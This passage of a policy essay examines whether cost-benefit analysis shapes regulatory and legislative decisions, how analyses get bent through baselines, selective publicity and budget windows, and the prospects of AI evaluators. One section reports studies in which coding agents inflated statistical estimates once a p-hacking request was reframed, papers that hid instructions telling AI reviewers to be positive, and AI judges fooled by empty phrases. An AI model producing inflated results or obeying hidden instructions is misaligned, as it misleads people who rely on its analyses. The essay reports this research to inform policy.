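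The net benefits in this study came from the agencies' own analyses, which weakens the first result. A careful analyst may improve a rule, which would raise the recorded net benefits, and also remove an exaggerated benefit from the estimate, which would lower them. The finding about politics may have cause and effect reversed, since doubtful benefits could be the reason a rule attracts attention.

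An older study did find that the quality of the documents mattered. In 1986 Magat and colleagues examined the documents supporting EPA's limits on industrial wastewater in the 1970s, checking whether the numbers were consistent and whether a reader could trace the results back to the data. Harrington and Morgenstern report that when the technical document failed this check, EPA's final limits were less strict than the proposed ones, by 33 percent for one measure of pollution and 44 percent for another. They also write that limits changed more when the document was more coherent, which seems to contradict their example. Either way, a weaker limit isn't necessarily a worse one, and the documents may have been poor because the industry was hard to regulate.

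### Transport projects in other countries

Harrington and Morgenstern wrote their review for an OECD meeting, but apart from six Canadian case studies, nearly all its evidence on decisions came from the United States. The best evidence from other countries is about transport, where governments compare many similar projects and researchers can see which ones were chosen.

*Relating cost-benefit analysis results with transport project decisions in the Netherlands* (Annema, Frenken and colleagues, 2017) examined 106 Dutch analyses from 2000 to 2012, covering 454 versions of transport projects. After allowing for other factors, it found no significant link between a version's net benefits and whether politicians chose it. But versions with positive net benefits were less likely to be rejected and more likely to stay under consideration, so analysis seems to have helped keep good projects in contention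 without making politicians more likely to choose them.

Even that protection failed for road pricing. Politicians rejected all 50 versions of road pricing and toll schemes, although 85 percent had positive net benefits. Annema and colleagues left this category out of their statistical models because it distorted the results, so their finding about protection doesn't cover the proposals where politicians most clearly overrode the analysis.

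Most of the earlier studies they review reach similar conclusions. Benefit-cost ratios largely explained the routes that California's highway planners chose between 1958 and 1966, but in Norway they were a significant factor in only four of 15 regions. A study of 68 British road schemes found no systematic link between benefit-cost results and decisions. Decision-makers there may still have used the analyses, since they had considered effects on noise, landscape and heritage that the analyses described but did not value in money.

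*Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) found that in Sweden, benefit-cost ratios strongly affected civil servants' choices, especially for expensive projects, but the same ratios affected politicians' choices only weakly, and only for small projects. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to matter. *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (2016) likewise found that the ratio was "virtually uncorrelated" with a road project's chance of entering the national plan. Governments in both countries tended to favor regions where they had strong electoral support.

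This difference between civil servants and politicians matters for legislatures because most evidence about impact analysis comes from agencies, where career officials make many of the decisions. That evidence may overstate how closely elected members will consider the same numbers.

### Case studies and interviews

People who worked on individual rules are more positive. In 1997 Richard Morgenstern published 12 case studies of EPA rules, mostly by economists who had worked on them. Every contributor thought the analysis had improved the rule. They reported that it lowered costs in all 12 cases and raised benefits in five.

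Some of the improvements were specific. Economists studying wastewater from chemical plants noticed that some pollutants would evaporate into the air instead of flowing into rivers, which other analyses had missed. Market studies found that banning many asbestos products would cost little because substitutes were readily available. The analysis of chemicals that damage the ozone layer covered a system for trading and banking permits, which EPA adopted.

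The case authors had reason to think well of their own work, so Morgenstern had outside experts review each case to limit this bias. He chose prominent rules, most of which had large analysis budgets. The authors admitted that they could not be certain what the analysis had changed, because so many other things influenced each rule.

Harrington and Morgenstern's account of these cases conflicts less with Farrow's statistics than it first appears to. According to Hahn and Tetlock, some of the authors said analysis helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but seldom changed how the agency saw the problem. Improving a detail such as the compliance schedule could save a lot of money without much changing the average cost per life saved across dozens of rules.

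Hahn and Tetlock also describe a rare example involving legislation. One of them helped draft the White House version of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Early drafts would have required controls on toxic emissions that were impossible to install or extremely expensive for what they achieved. The final law was milder, partly because of the economic analysis. This is one participant's recollection, but in this case the analysis was available while the bill was still being written.

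Williams, who had spent more than 25 years in similar work at the Food and Drug Administration, interviewed senior economists at seven agencies and departments for *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies* (2008). On a scale from 1 to 10, the economists rated their actual influence at about 5 on average and thought it should be about 7.5. Individual ratings of actual influence ranged from 2 to 10, so an average across agencies may hide some where analysis matters a great deal and others where it hardly matters.

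None of the economists thought that a benefit-cost result should dictate the decision. Williams also objected to Hahn and Tetlock's conclusion because outsiders can't see the internal discussions in which an economist talks an agency out of something. The objection is fair, but people tend to overestimate their influence on meetings they attended.

### When analysis mattered

The case studies and interviews suggest four conditions under which analysis is more likely to change a decision. Nobody has tested them together, and they come largely from economists explaining their own successes and disappointments.

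Insiders mention timing most often. Several of Morgenstern's contributors said that agencies often began the analysis only after choosing their preferred option. The analyst could then do little except support the choice or deliver unwelcome news. One economist told Williams that the purpose of such a document was "just to put a nice neat packaging on it".

A legislature also gets analysis too late if it orders it after a sponsor has announced a bill and negotiated support for it. AI could roughly compare the options before anyone drafts a bill. That would help where analysis came late because it took months, but not where the sponsor had already decided.

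The law must also allow the decision-maker to act on the result. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) examines EPA decisions on cancer risks from 39 asbestos products, 245 uses of pesticides on food crops and 40 sources of air pollution. The laws on asbestos and pesticides required EPA to balance costs against benefits, while the law on air pollution prohibited it. Costs and benefits helped explain EPA's decisions under all three laws, even the one that prohibited balancing. A 1987 court ruling effectively ended balancing under that law.

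Legislatures have more room than agencies to act on analysis, because they can change a law that stands in the way. They can also take that room away from agencies. A member who votes to forbid an agency from considering costs is voting to limit how much the agency's later analyses can affect its decisions.

Analysis can also change a decision only if the political question is still open. Shapiro suggests that OIRA may already be able to give economics an important role on issues that attract little political attention. On prominent issues, he expects politics to prevail even if agencies had to fill in a standard scorecard for each rule. The Swedish politicians' choices and the Dutch rejection of road pricing fit this pattern. An AI analysis is therefore more likely to change a technical bill on, say, food labeling than a party's main tax proposal, although the tax proposal may affect far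 more people.

But a question can be open even when the decision-maker starts with a strong preference. The Reagan administration came to office wanting to scrap the limits on lead in gasoline and ended up tightening them. That outcome depended on officials being willing to be persuaded, which is harder to require by rule than early analysis. One of Williams's interviewees wished that decision-makers would say whether anything could change their minds. Another said that officials in the agency measured success by the number of rules they issued, so nobody got credit for examining ten problems and deciding that eight of them needed no rule.

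Williams found that economists generally reported more influence where a statute, rather than only a presidential order, required the agency to consider economics. A legal duty may make officials want the economists' findings, if only because they will have to use them to defend themselves, or it may just make officials more careful to appear interested.

### Experiments with officials and AI advice

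Experiments can supply the comparison that studies of real rules lack, because researchers can give evidence to some officials and not to others. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to adopt such letters. In a separate experiment, officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them.

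Reminder letters are cheap and legal, and few people have strong political feelings about them, so this was a favorable case. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) studied a more partisan question by asking 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public and private services. The politicians tended to misread information that conflicted with their existing views. More evidence increased this bias, though the researchers had expected a reduction. A longer AI analysis could have the same effect on members who already have a position, although interpreting figures in a survey is not the same as voting on a bill after a debate.

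Governments that want evidence don't always act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials of changes to their communications with residents. The cities later adopted the tested change in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of which changes they adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had modified a message the city already sent. These cities had chosen to run the trials, so inertia probably explains more of the result than hostility to evidence.

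Experiments on advice from algorithms have found both too much trust and too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. New members of a legislature might therefore trust an AI forecast too readily, while its experienced budget staff trust it too little.

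*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, which did not use civil servants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful.

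All these experiments used simpler systems than those of late 2026. A model that can answer objections in conversation may be more persuasive than a number on a screen. The experiments also offer little guidance on how legislators would respond to such a model over months of work on a bill.

### Following advice and deciding well

An analysis that officials follow more often helps only if it is better than their own judgment. A simple formula shows this for a choice between two options:

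Chance of a right decision = p + f(q − p)

Here p is the chance that the official would choose correctly without the analysis, q is the chance that the analysis recommends the right option, and f is how often the official follows the recommendation. The formula assumes that the official can't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

| Analysis is right | Never followed | Followed half the time | Always followed |
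|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent of the time | 60 percent | 65 percent | 70 percent |
| 50 percent of the time | 60 percent | 55 percent | 50 percent |

In both rows, the official would be right 60 percent of the time without the AI system. A legislature that counts how often its members accept the system's recommendations measures only f, and would see the same rise in influence in either row. An official who accepts only recommendations that match what they already prefer will stay at 60 percent however good the system is, because those recommendations never change a decision.

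EPA's asbestos decisions are a real case of influence without clear improvement. Van Houtven and Cropper modeled the agency as banning a product when

aM + bC + u > 0

where M is the number of cancer cases that a ban would avoid, C is its cost in millions of dollars and u stands for everything else, including politics. They estimated a at 4.85 and b at −0.099. Leaving u aside, EPA would ban a product whenever the cost per case avoided was below −a/b, or about $49 million. The model correctly predicted 87 percent of the decisions for the 31 products with complete data, so the agency's choices tracked its estimates of costs and benefits closely.

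Yet $49 million was about ten times the $5 million per life that economists had inferred from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. EPA had also assumed that every substitute for asbestos was harmless, and it discounted future costs without allowing for the decades many of the cancers would take to develop. Van Houtven and Cropper note that both choices made the bans look better than they were. Someone who values preventing cancer very highly could still defend the decisions. But if the risk estimates were wrong, an agency that followed them more closely would have made more mistakes.

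The same would be true of an AI system that many members consult. When separate analysts advise on different bills, some of their errors will differ, but a single system that wrongly predicts how firms respond to taxes could repeat the error in its advice on every tax bill. The error would affect more of those bills if members trusted the system more.

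## How analyses are bent towards a chosen answer

An analysis can also mislead because somebody wanted a particular answer. Officials can usually get that answer without inventing numbers. They can decide first and analyze afterwards, pick a convenient comparison, publicize only the favorable results, or keep a proposal small enough to avoid requiring an analysis. Most of these choices can have innocent explanations, so gaming is hard to prove.

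### Deciding first and analyzing afterwards

In 2005 EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which required power plants in the eastern United States to cut sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by 60 to 70 percent. The economist Keohane notes that projected costs were billions of dollars a year and estimated benefits were nearly $100 billion. The law professor Wendy Wagner studied EPA's analysis of the rule and saw it as evidence that agencies may write these documents mainly to promote their decisions. She suggested that such an analysis may simply be a support document for litigation (Harrington, Heinzerling and Morgenstern, *Reforming Regulatory Impact Analysis*, 2009).

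EPA's analysis mostly fits her reading. The agency compared the rule only with existing regulation, so readers could not tell from the analysis whether a stricter or looser limit would have been better. It covered children's asthma symptoms in great detail but did not analyze deaths from ozone or damage to ecosystems. Leaving out the benefits of reducing those harms made the rule look worse, which is odd if EPA wanted to promote it. Perhaps the agency stopped once it had enough to defend the rule.

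Harrington and colleagues explain that an agency might study only one option because others might turn out to have higher net benefits than the one it prefers, and it would then have to justify rejecting them. They don't accept lack of money as an excuse, because an agency that has spent more than $1 million on an analysis can afford one or two more runs of its model. Timing is also a problem, because mid-level staff sometimes settle the main elements of a rule early, and others then start work on monitoring and enforcement. EPA's procedures gave top officials the draft analysis only three weeks before the final review, and staff reportedly often missed that deadline.

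To detect this, a reader can check whether the agency committed itself to an option before its economists first compared options. A late comparison, or none, is a warning sign but not proof of bad faith, because the statute may have left the agency only one lawful option.

The officials who review analyses can bend them too. Shapiro cites interviews from the Reagan years in which an OMB official described analysis as a "key" for holding up EPA's actions when OMB's real objections were budgetary, philosophical or political. In a dispute over air quality standards, more analysis might have justified a stricter limit. Apparently the officials who liked analysis only when it favored less regulation won the argument, and nobody did the additional analysis, an omission much harder to detect than a slanted study.

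### Choosing a helpful comparison

In 2003 EPA was working on a rule that would have made power plants cut their mercury emissions by nearly 90 percent by about 2007. Top managers told the analysts to drop it and work on a different rule, which let plants trade emission permits and would not achieve its 70 percent cut until nearly 2030. EPA compared the new rule with a baseline of no mercury policy, so the rule appeared to reduce emissions. Compared with the abandoned rule, it would have appeared to allow more mercury emissions for two decades, at a lower cost.

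Harrington and colleagues take no position on which rule was better. EPA estimated that even the weaker rule had negative net benefits, so a faster and stricter one might have done worse on that measure. But the choice of baseline hid how many options EPA had. Outsiders can detect this method by recalculating the result against every plausible baseline and by asking which options the agency worked on and then dropped.

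### Publicizing one side of the results

On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) projected "over $1.3 trillion in savings" from 2027 through 2055, about $1.1 trillion from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from chargers that people would no longer have to buy. It gave no figure for the extra fuel that less efficient vehicles would burn, and no net total.

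EPA's full analysis did include net totals for four scenarios, ranging from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). The net cost came from the scenario that used the government's reference forecast of fuel prices and counted fuel savings over a vehicle's lifetime, which the Niskanen Center's *EPA's Deregulatory Claim Doesn't Survive Its Own Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes as standard practice. In the other three, EPA assumed that oil would fall to $47 a barrel, stopped counting fuel savings after two and a half years, or did both. It ran no scenario with high oil prices, although the same government forecasters publish one.

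EPA told FactCheck.org (*EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, 2026) that it had reported eight results (four scenarios at two discount rates) and had not singled out any "to suit a narrative". This fairly describes the analysis, but not the fact sheet.

EPA also had an argument for counting only two and a half years of fuel savings. Some evidence suggests that car buyers will pay upfront for only about that much. If they hold back because efficient cars are worse in other ways, counting all the later savings would overstate what the standards are worth to them. The economists Kenneth Gillingham and Mark Jacobsen replied that the research does not support this assumption. They added that EPA had already included the cost of keeping vehicles' performance unchanged, so it was counting lost performance twice.

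The larger omission was the value of reducing pollution. In 2024 EPA valued the climate benefits of the car standards at $1.6 trillion and the health benefits of less particle pollution at $200 billion. In 2026 it put no dollar value on either, citing uncertainty. It therefore found net benefits from adopting the standards in 2024 and from repealing them in three of its four scenarios in 2026. Some of the reversal had ordinary causes, such as the end of tax credits for electric vehicles. But E&E News' *Inside EPA’s analysis for killing the endangerment finding* reports that EPA's analysis for the draft repeal reused the earlier modeling with new assumptions and was about 3.5 percent as long as the two analyses it replaced.

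EPA's stated reason for the repeal was that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicles to address climate change, so the $1.3 trillion figure was more useful for promoting the decision than for making it. A reader can catch this method by comparing the press release with the summary table and asking for the net figure in every scenario. Checking the assumptions takes more work. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* reports new modeling from which researchers concluded that EPA had counted only about 25 percent of households' actual fuel savings.

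### Avoiding the requirement

An agency can also avoid the full analysis by keeping a rule below the $100 million threshold. Nou (2013) explains in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* that an agency could split a rule with an effect of $150 million into two rules of $75 million each. Richard Belzer, an economist at OIRA from 1988 to 1998, said in a court declaration that he "often observed" agencies trying to do this. An agency near the threshold could also choose a discount rate or studies that keep its estimate below $100 million.

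Agencies can also avoid review by labeling a rule as not significant. They make the first judgment about significance, and OIRA has only ten days to disagree. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture gave this label to a rule that would have made its contractors certify that they and their suppliers obeyed all labor laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the rule novel and burdensome and suggested that the department had been "disingenuous". Nou doesn't endorse the accusation, but agrees that the rule was plausibly significant.

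The third way is to issue guidance instead of a rule. Guidance tells companies how an agency interprets the law or plans to enforce it. It isn't legally binding, but a company that needs the agency's approval may follow it anyway. Agencies generally don't have to analyze the costs and benefits of guidance.

Agencies have a reason to avoid review, because each change it leads to can upset a compromise that took the agency years to reach. Nou cites a 2003 government audit that found review had led to significant or material changes in 51 of 85 rules.

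If agencies shaped rules to avoid the $100 million threshold, unusually many rules should have estimates just below it and unusually few just above it. If agencies split rules, the same office should also issue several related ones within a short time. Researchers can look for both patterns, though many small rules have no published estimate.

### Understating what a project will cost

The sponsor of a railway or bridge usually gains from a low cost estimate. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and that forecasters would learn from them, so the best explanation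 was "strategic misrepresentation", or lying.

The overrun figures show that forecasters' errors are not equally likely in either direction. They don't show whether the planners lied or were optimistic, because a planner who sincerely believes a low estimate will produce the same overrun. The winner's curse also contributes to the overruns. Proving a lie would require evidence of what the planners believed, such as a higher estimate they kept to themselves.

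A legislature can use what similar projects actually cost to correct a low estimate, without having to establish anyone's motives. This method is called reference class forecasting. Rail projects in the sample cost about 45 percent more than estimated on average, so a sponsor who promises a railway for $1 billion should have to explain why it won't cost closer to $1.45 billion.

### Budget scores and the ten-year window

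Budget scores are the closest legislative parallel, because congressional rules attach consequences to them and drafters know how CBO calculates them. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the agency's analysts assess a bill as written, without allowing for what Congress intends or how it might later amend the law. Their estimates usually cover five or ten years. These conventions mean CBO doesn't have to guess what Congress will do, but they also let drafters know in advance which costs will not be counted.

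Suppose a new program would cost $50 billion a year.

| Design | Ten-year score | Cost in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at once and is permanent | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Starts in year 4 and is permanent | $350 billion | $50 billion |
| Starts at once and expires after year 5 | $250 billion | nothing, or $50 billion if Congress extends it |

The second design has a delayed start, and the third has a sunset, a date on which the law expires. Congress has used both. The main insurance subsidies in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 began in 2014, so the first ten-year budget estimate included only six years of them. In 2017 Congress set most of its tax cuts for individuals to expire after 2025, which kept the bill within its budget limit and helped it comply with a Senate rule against adding to deficits after the ten-year window.

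Drafters can lower a score further by collecting money early and paying it out late. The CLASS Act, part of the Affordable Care Act, created voluntary insurance for long-term care. Members had to pay premiums for at least five years before they could claim benefits. CBO estimated the program would reduce deficits by about $70 billion through 2019, roughly half of the $143 billion reduction it projected for the whole health care package.

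In a simplified version, premiums bring in $10 billion a year from the first year and benefits cost $15 billion a year from the sixth. The program gains $25 billion in its first ten years, loses $50 billion in the next ten, and keeps losing $5 billion a year after that. CBO did warn that the real program would eventually add to deficits. In October 2011 the administration announced that it could not make the program solvent, and Congress repealed it in January 2013. The program never collected a premium, so it produced none of the expected $70 billion.

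The five-year wait also had a legitimate purpose, which was to stop people from joining only when they already needed care. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the drafters wanted sound insurance, a better score or both. The simplest test for all these timing devices is to look at the balance in year 10 and in the following decade.

The tax cuts of 2017 led to a dispute over the baseline when they were about to expire. CBO normally measures bills against current law, under which the cuts would end. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured their tax and spending bill against "current policy", which assumed that the cuts would continue. CBO calculated the effect of the Senate's version both ways:

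| Baseline | Effect on deficits through 2034 |
|---|---|
| Current law | about $3.3 trillion higher |
| Current policy | about $0.5 trillion lower |

The bill was the same in both rows, so the difference of about $3.8 trillion came entirely from the baseline. Supporters of the change pointed out that CBO's baseline rules already assume many large spending programs will continue after they expire, and they saw no reason to treat taxes differently. That is a reasonable argument for using one convention from the start, but not for switching partway through. The sponsors had already benefited in 2017 from a score that assumed the cuts would end, and after a switch, no score ever counts the later years. Congress could enact a one-year tax cut at a reported cost of $400 billion, then extend it forever at a reported cost of zero.

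A reader can detect a switch in baseline by checking which one the sponsors used when they first passed the policy. Analysts can also help by publishing the results under both baselines, as CBO did in 2025.

### Does writing to the score do any good?

Sponsors who write a bill to get a good score may also improve it. In 2009 President Obama said that his health plan should cost about $900 billion over ten years and not add to the deficit. Its drafters had to limit the subsidies, reduce payments to hospitals and private Medicare plans, and raise taxes. Without a score, they could have promised the benefits and left someone else to pay for them. A sponsor who cuts a subsidy after learning from CBO that it costs twice as much as expected is using the score as intended.

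Some changes to a bill alter its effects, while others alter only the part CBO counts. Cutting a subsidy saves money under any baseline and over any period. Moving a payment from year 10 to year 11 improves a ten-year score, but the government still has to pay. Many changes do both. For example, delaying a program by three years saves three years of spending, but it also makes the program's ongoing cost look lower than it is. A legislature can separate the two by recalculating the score over a longer period or against another baseline and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

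### How common gaming is

These cases show that each method exists, but not how often anyone uses it, because people write about striking cases. The evidence also varies greatly between methods.

The evidence that analyses are bent towards a chosen answer is strongest for public works, where a large sample shows that costs were underestimated far too often for chance to explain, although the motive is inferred. Economists from several agencies have described analyses done after the decision was made, and European reviewers have complained about options designed to support a favorite. Former OIRA officials have described agencies splitting rules, but there is no count of how often this happens.

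In the one large test of guidance, *Strategic or Sincere?*, Raso (2010) found that agency leaders did not issue guidance strategically, use it for ideological policies or issue it on a large scale. He concluded that critics had overstated the problem. His data came from a Bush administration order on guidance that largely let agencies decide which documents were significant, so an agency could have hidden an important policy by leaving it out. Still, critics who call the strategic use of guidance widespread have not produced better data. Mendelson and Wiener (2014) decline to say whether agencies' avoidance of OIRA is "a crisis or a mirage".

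Budget scores are different because the sunsets and delays are visible in the text of the law. Everyone agrees that Congress uses them often, but there is disagreement about why. A legislature that attaches consequences to an AI analysis should therefore expect some gaming, especially on expensive bills, but nobody knows what share of analyses it would affect.

### Running the analysis until it says yes

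Congressional offices can already ask CBO about a draft bill. CBO answers thousands of requests for technical assistance a year, often with preliminary estimates, and it may keep its advice on draft legislation confidential. But its analysts have limited time, and one who has seen six versions of a bill may well notice that the sponsor is adjusting it to get a favorable estimate. A sponsor with access to an AI evaluator could try hundreds of versions in an afternoon without anyone knowing.

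The sponsor might not even have to change the bill. Suppose its true net benefits are −$100 million. The AI system's estimates are right on average, but they vary from run to run in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of $80 million. The sponsor runs the system several times and publishes only the best result. On average that result is

Best result = μ + σ × m(n)

where μ is the true value, σ is the standard deviation and m(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 draws m is about 1.87, so the best result averages −100 + 80 × 1.87, or about +$50 million.

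| Independent runs | Average best result | Chance that at least one is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100 million | 11 percent |
| 5 | −$7 million | 43 percent |
| 20 | +$49 million | 89 percent |
| 100 | +$101 million | over 99.9 percent |

Nobody has lied about any single run, and the system has no bias. If the sponsor had published the average of the 20 runs, it would almost certainly have fallen between −$150 million and −$50 million. The runs may share some errors, which averaging can't remove but which leave the sponsor less variation to exploit. If the runs shared half their variance, the best of 20 would average only about +$6 million.

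An auditor can check whether the sponsor picked a favorable result by running the system again on the same text. If 20 new runs average −$100 million and the sponsor published +$50 million, the sponsor either got an unusually high figure by chance or selected it from several runs. A record of every run would show which happened.

A legislature could instead fix the software so that the same text always gets the same answer. A sponsor would then gain nothing from repeated runs but could still gain from redrafting, because each new wording can produce a new error in the bill's favor. Suppose a sponsor writes 20 versions whose true net benefits average −$100 million, with a standard deviation of $40 million, and the system's errors still have a standard deviation of $80 million. The version with the best score will appear to be worth about +$67 million but will really be worth about −$67 million.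 Defenders of writing to the score are partly right, because redrafting has improved the bill by about $33 million, but four-fifths of the $167 million rise in the score is error.

### Evidence from AI systems

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that selective analysis with language models is easy. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label texts for tasks from published social science, then tested hypotheses on the labels. Even with the best models, about one hypothesis in three led to a wrong conclusion. Someone who deliberately tried a few models and a handful of differently worded instructions could make almost anything look statistically significant. Labeling text is simpler than forecasting a law's effects, so an analyst working on a bill would probably have more choices to exploit.

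Models may also refuse to help, depending on how the request is presented. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) asked two AI coding agents to reanalyze data from studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused when the researchers openly asked them to manufacture a significant result. When they presented the same task as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents tried many versions of the analysis and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was worse for observational studies than for randomized experiments, because observational studies leave the analyst more choices. Most evidence about the effects of laws comes from observational studies.

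Authors have also begun to write for automated evaluators. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions that told AI reviewers to be positive. Software can block that trick by removing text that people can't see. Weaknesses in the evaluator's judgment are harder to fix. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that AI judges often marked an answer correct when it contained only an empty opening phrase. The AI judge that scored the Romanian memoranda tended to give longer texts higher marks, and a drafter could discover by trial and error that length helped without knowing why.

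Nobody seems to have published a test in which people revised real bills to get a better result from an AI impact analysis. The research papers and test answers are only indirect evidence, and developers can fix weaknesses once they know about them. But a bill's sponsor has more time and more at stake than most people who submit a paper.

### Using AI to find gaming

AI systems could also do much of the checking described above. They could check whether a press release gives the net figure, recalculate a result with other baselines and discount rates, and look for costs that begin just after the budget window. They could also search thousands of rules for pairs that look like one rule split in two. People have always been able to do this work, but they have seldom had time to do it for every proposal.

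False alarms would be common where gaming is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 small rules were created by deliberately splitting larger ones, and a tool flags 90 percent of those 20 and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 18 rules correctly and 49 wrongly, so a flag would be a reason to ask the agency for an explanation but would not prove that it had split a rule. Sponsors with the same tool could also keep redrafting until it flagged nothing.

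## How a method fixes values in advance

A value default is a judgement about what matters that a method or model applies unless someone changes it. Gaming distorts only the analyses that someone decides to game, but a value default affects every analysis done with the method, even when the analyst is honest. Most people who apply a default had no part in choosing it.

### Whom the defaults favor

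A discount rate gives more weight to people alive today than to people who will live later. At 7 percent, preventing 868 deaths a century from now counts about as much as preventing one today. The number is 19 at 3 percent and seven at 2 percent.

Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ reduces the weight of people's welfare merely because it comes later. Of the three, only g is a forecast. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent for δ, 1 for η and 1.3 percent for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. His critic William Nordhaus used roughly 1.5 percent for δ, 2 for η and 2 percent for g, which gives 5.5 percent. If both had expected growth of 1.3 percent, their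 rates would still have differed by 2.7 percentage points.

Stern saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they are born later. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match what investors earn, since money spent on the climate could be invested for those same people instead. His argument is strong if somebody will invest the money and pass it on, but a benefit-cost analysis includes no check on whether anyone will.

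Measuring benefits by willingness to pay favors people with money. Suppose a $2 million filter would remove the same health risk from either of two towns of 10,000 people. Residents of the rich town would pay $300 each, or $3 million in total, and residents of the poor town $100 each, or $1 million. Only the rich town's filter passes a cost-benefit test. American agencies avoid this bias when valuing lives by using one value of a statistical life for everybody, but they don't use uniform values for every effect. The Department of Transportation's guidance has valued an hour of leisure travel more highly for airline passengers than for drivers, because airline passengers tend to earn more.

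The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 offered agencies income weights to correct for this:

Weight on a household's dollar = (median income ÷ household income)^1.4

A dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for a household on half the median income, and about 0.38 times as much for one on twice the median. The exponent that sets these weights is the same η that appears in the discount rate. An analyst who discounts the future because our descendants will be richer, but counts every dollar equally today, gives less weight to richer people's dollars across generations but not within one. An analyst who discounts only because investments earn a return can avoid this objection.

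Analysts who count years of life instead of lives favor the young. Suppose one rule would save 100 people with ten years left to live, and another would save 30 people with forty years left. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years (1,200 against 1,000). Fine particle pollution kills mostly older people, so counting years makes clean air rules look less valuable. When EPA analyzed President George W. Bush's Clear Skies bill, one of its estimates valued people over 70 at 37 percent less than younger adults. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", and EPA abandoned it in 2003.

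Leaving out effects that have no monetary value favors whoever would bear the costs that are counted. That is usually a regulated industry, because a pollution filter has a known price and an undamaged wetland usually doesn't. The omission can also favor regulation, for example when a security rule reduces privacy that nobody has priced.

### Counting costs alone

A regulatory budget limits the compliance costs that rules may impose and leaves out their benefits by design. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, required agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one they issued. It also required the total cost of that year's new rules, minus the savings from repeals, to be well below zero. Trump's first administration had used a two-for-one version, and Britain began with one-for-one in 2011.

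Suppose a new rule costs $100 million a year and produces benefits of $500 million. To offset it, the agency repeals old rules that also cost $100 million.

| Yearly benefits of the repealed rules | Change in the regulatory budget | Change in net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | zero | +$450 million |
| $900 million | zero | −$400 million |

Defenders of the regulatory budget point out that a department's ordinary budget also counts only spending, and that its limit makes officials choose between worthwhile programs. They add that agencies seldom revisit old rules unless forced to. Both points are fair, and Executive Order 12866 still requires agencies to weigh benefits, so a new rule has to satisfy both that order and the one that set the regulatory budget. But the regulatory budget gives an agency a reason to repeal its most expensive rules, which may not be its worst.

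### Circular A-4, 2003 to 2025

If defaults become entrenched, they should outlast the governments that set them and the evidence behind them. The 7 percent discount rate has outlasted both. OMB adopted it in 1992 to replace a 10 percent rate that had stood for twenty years. Circular A-4 kept it in 2003 and added a 3 percent rate, based on what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation. Bond returns then fell for most of two decades, but agencies kept using both rates under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

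The November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 replaced the earlier discount rates with a default of 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects in the distant future. It also gave agencies guidance on assessing who gains and loses from a rule and on when to count effects abroad, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. To keep the rate from becoming outdated again, OMB (2023) planned to update its estimate every three years, starting in 2026.

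According to Xie, the revised circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. OMB withdrew it in February 2025, fifteen months after it replaced the 2003 version, which had lasted twenty years.

EPA's software changed more slowly than the policy. In September 2025, the agency told users of its health benefits tool, COBRA, to return to discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, but the tool still used 2 percent by default, according to EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites. EDGI also reported experts' objection that a statute requires peer review of such guidance. Nearly ten months after Trump's order, OMB had not requested peer review.

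### The social cost of carbon

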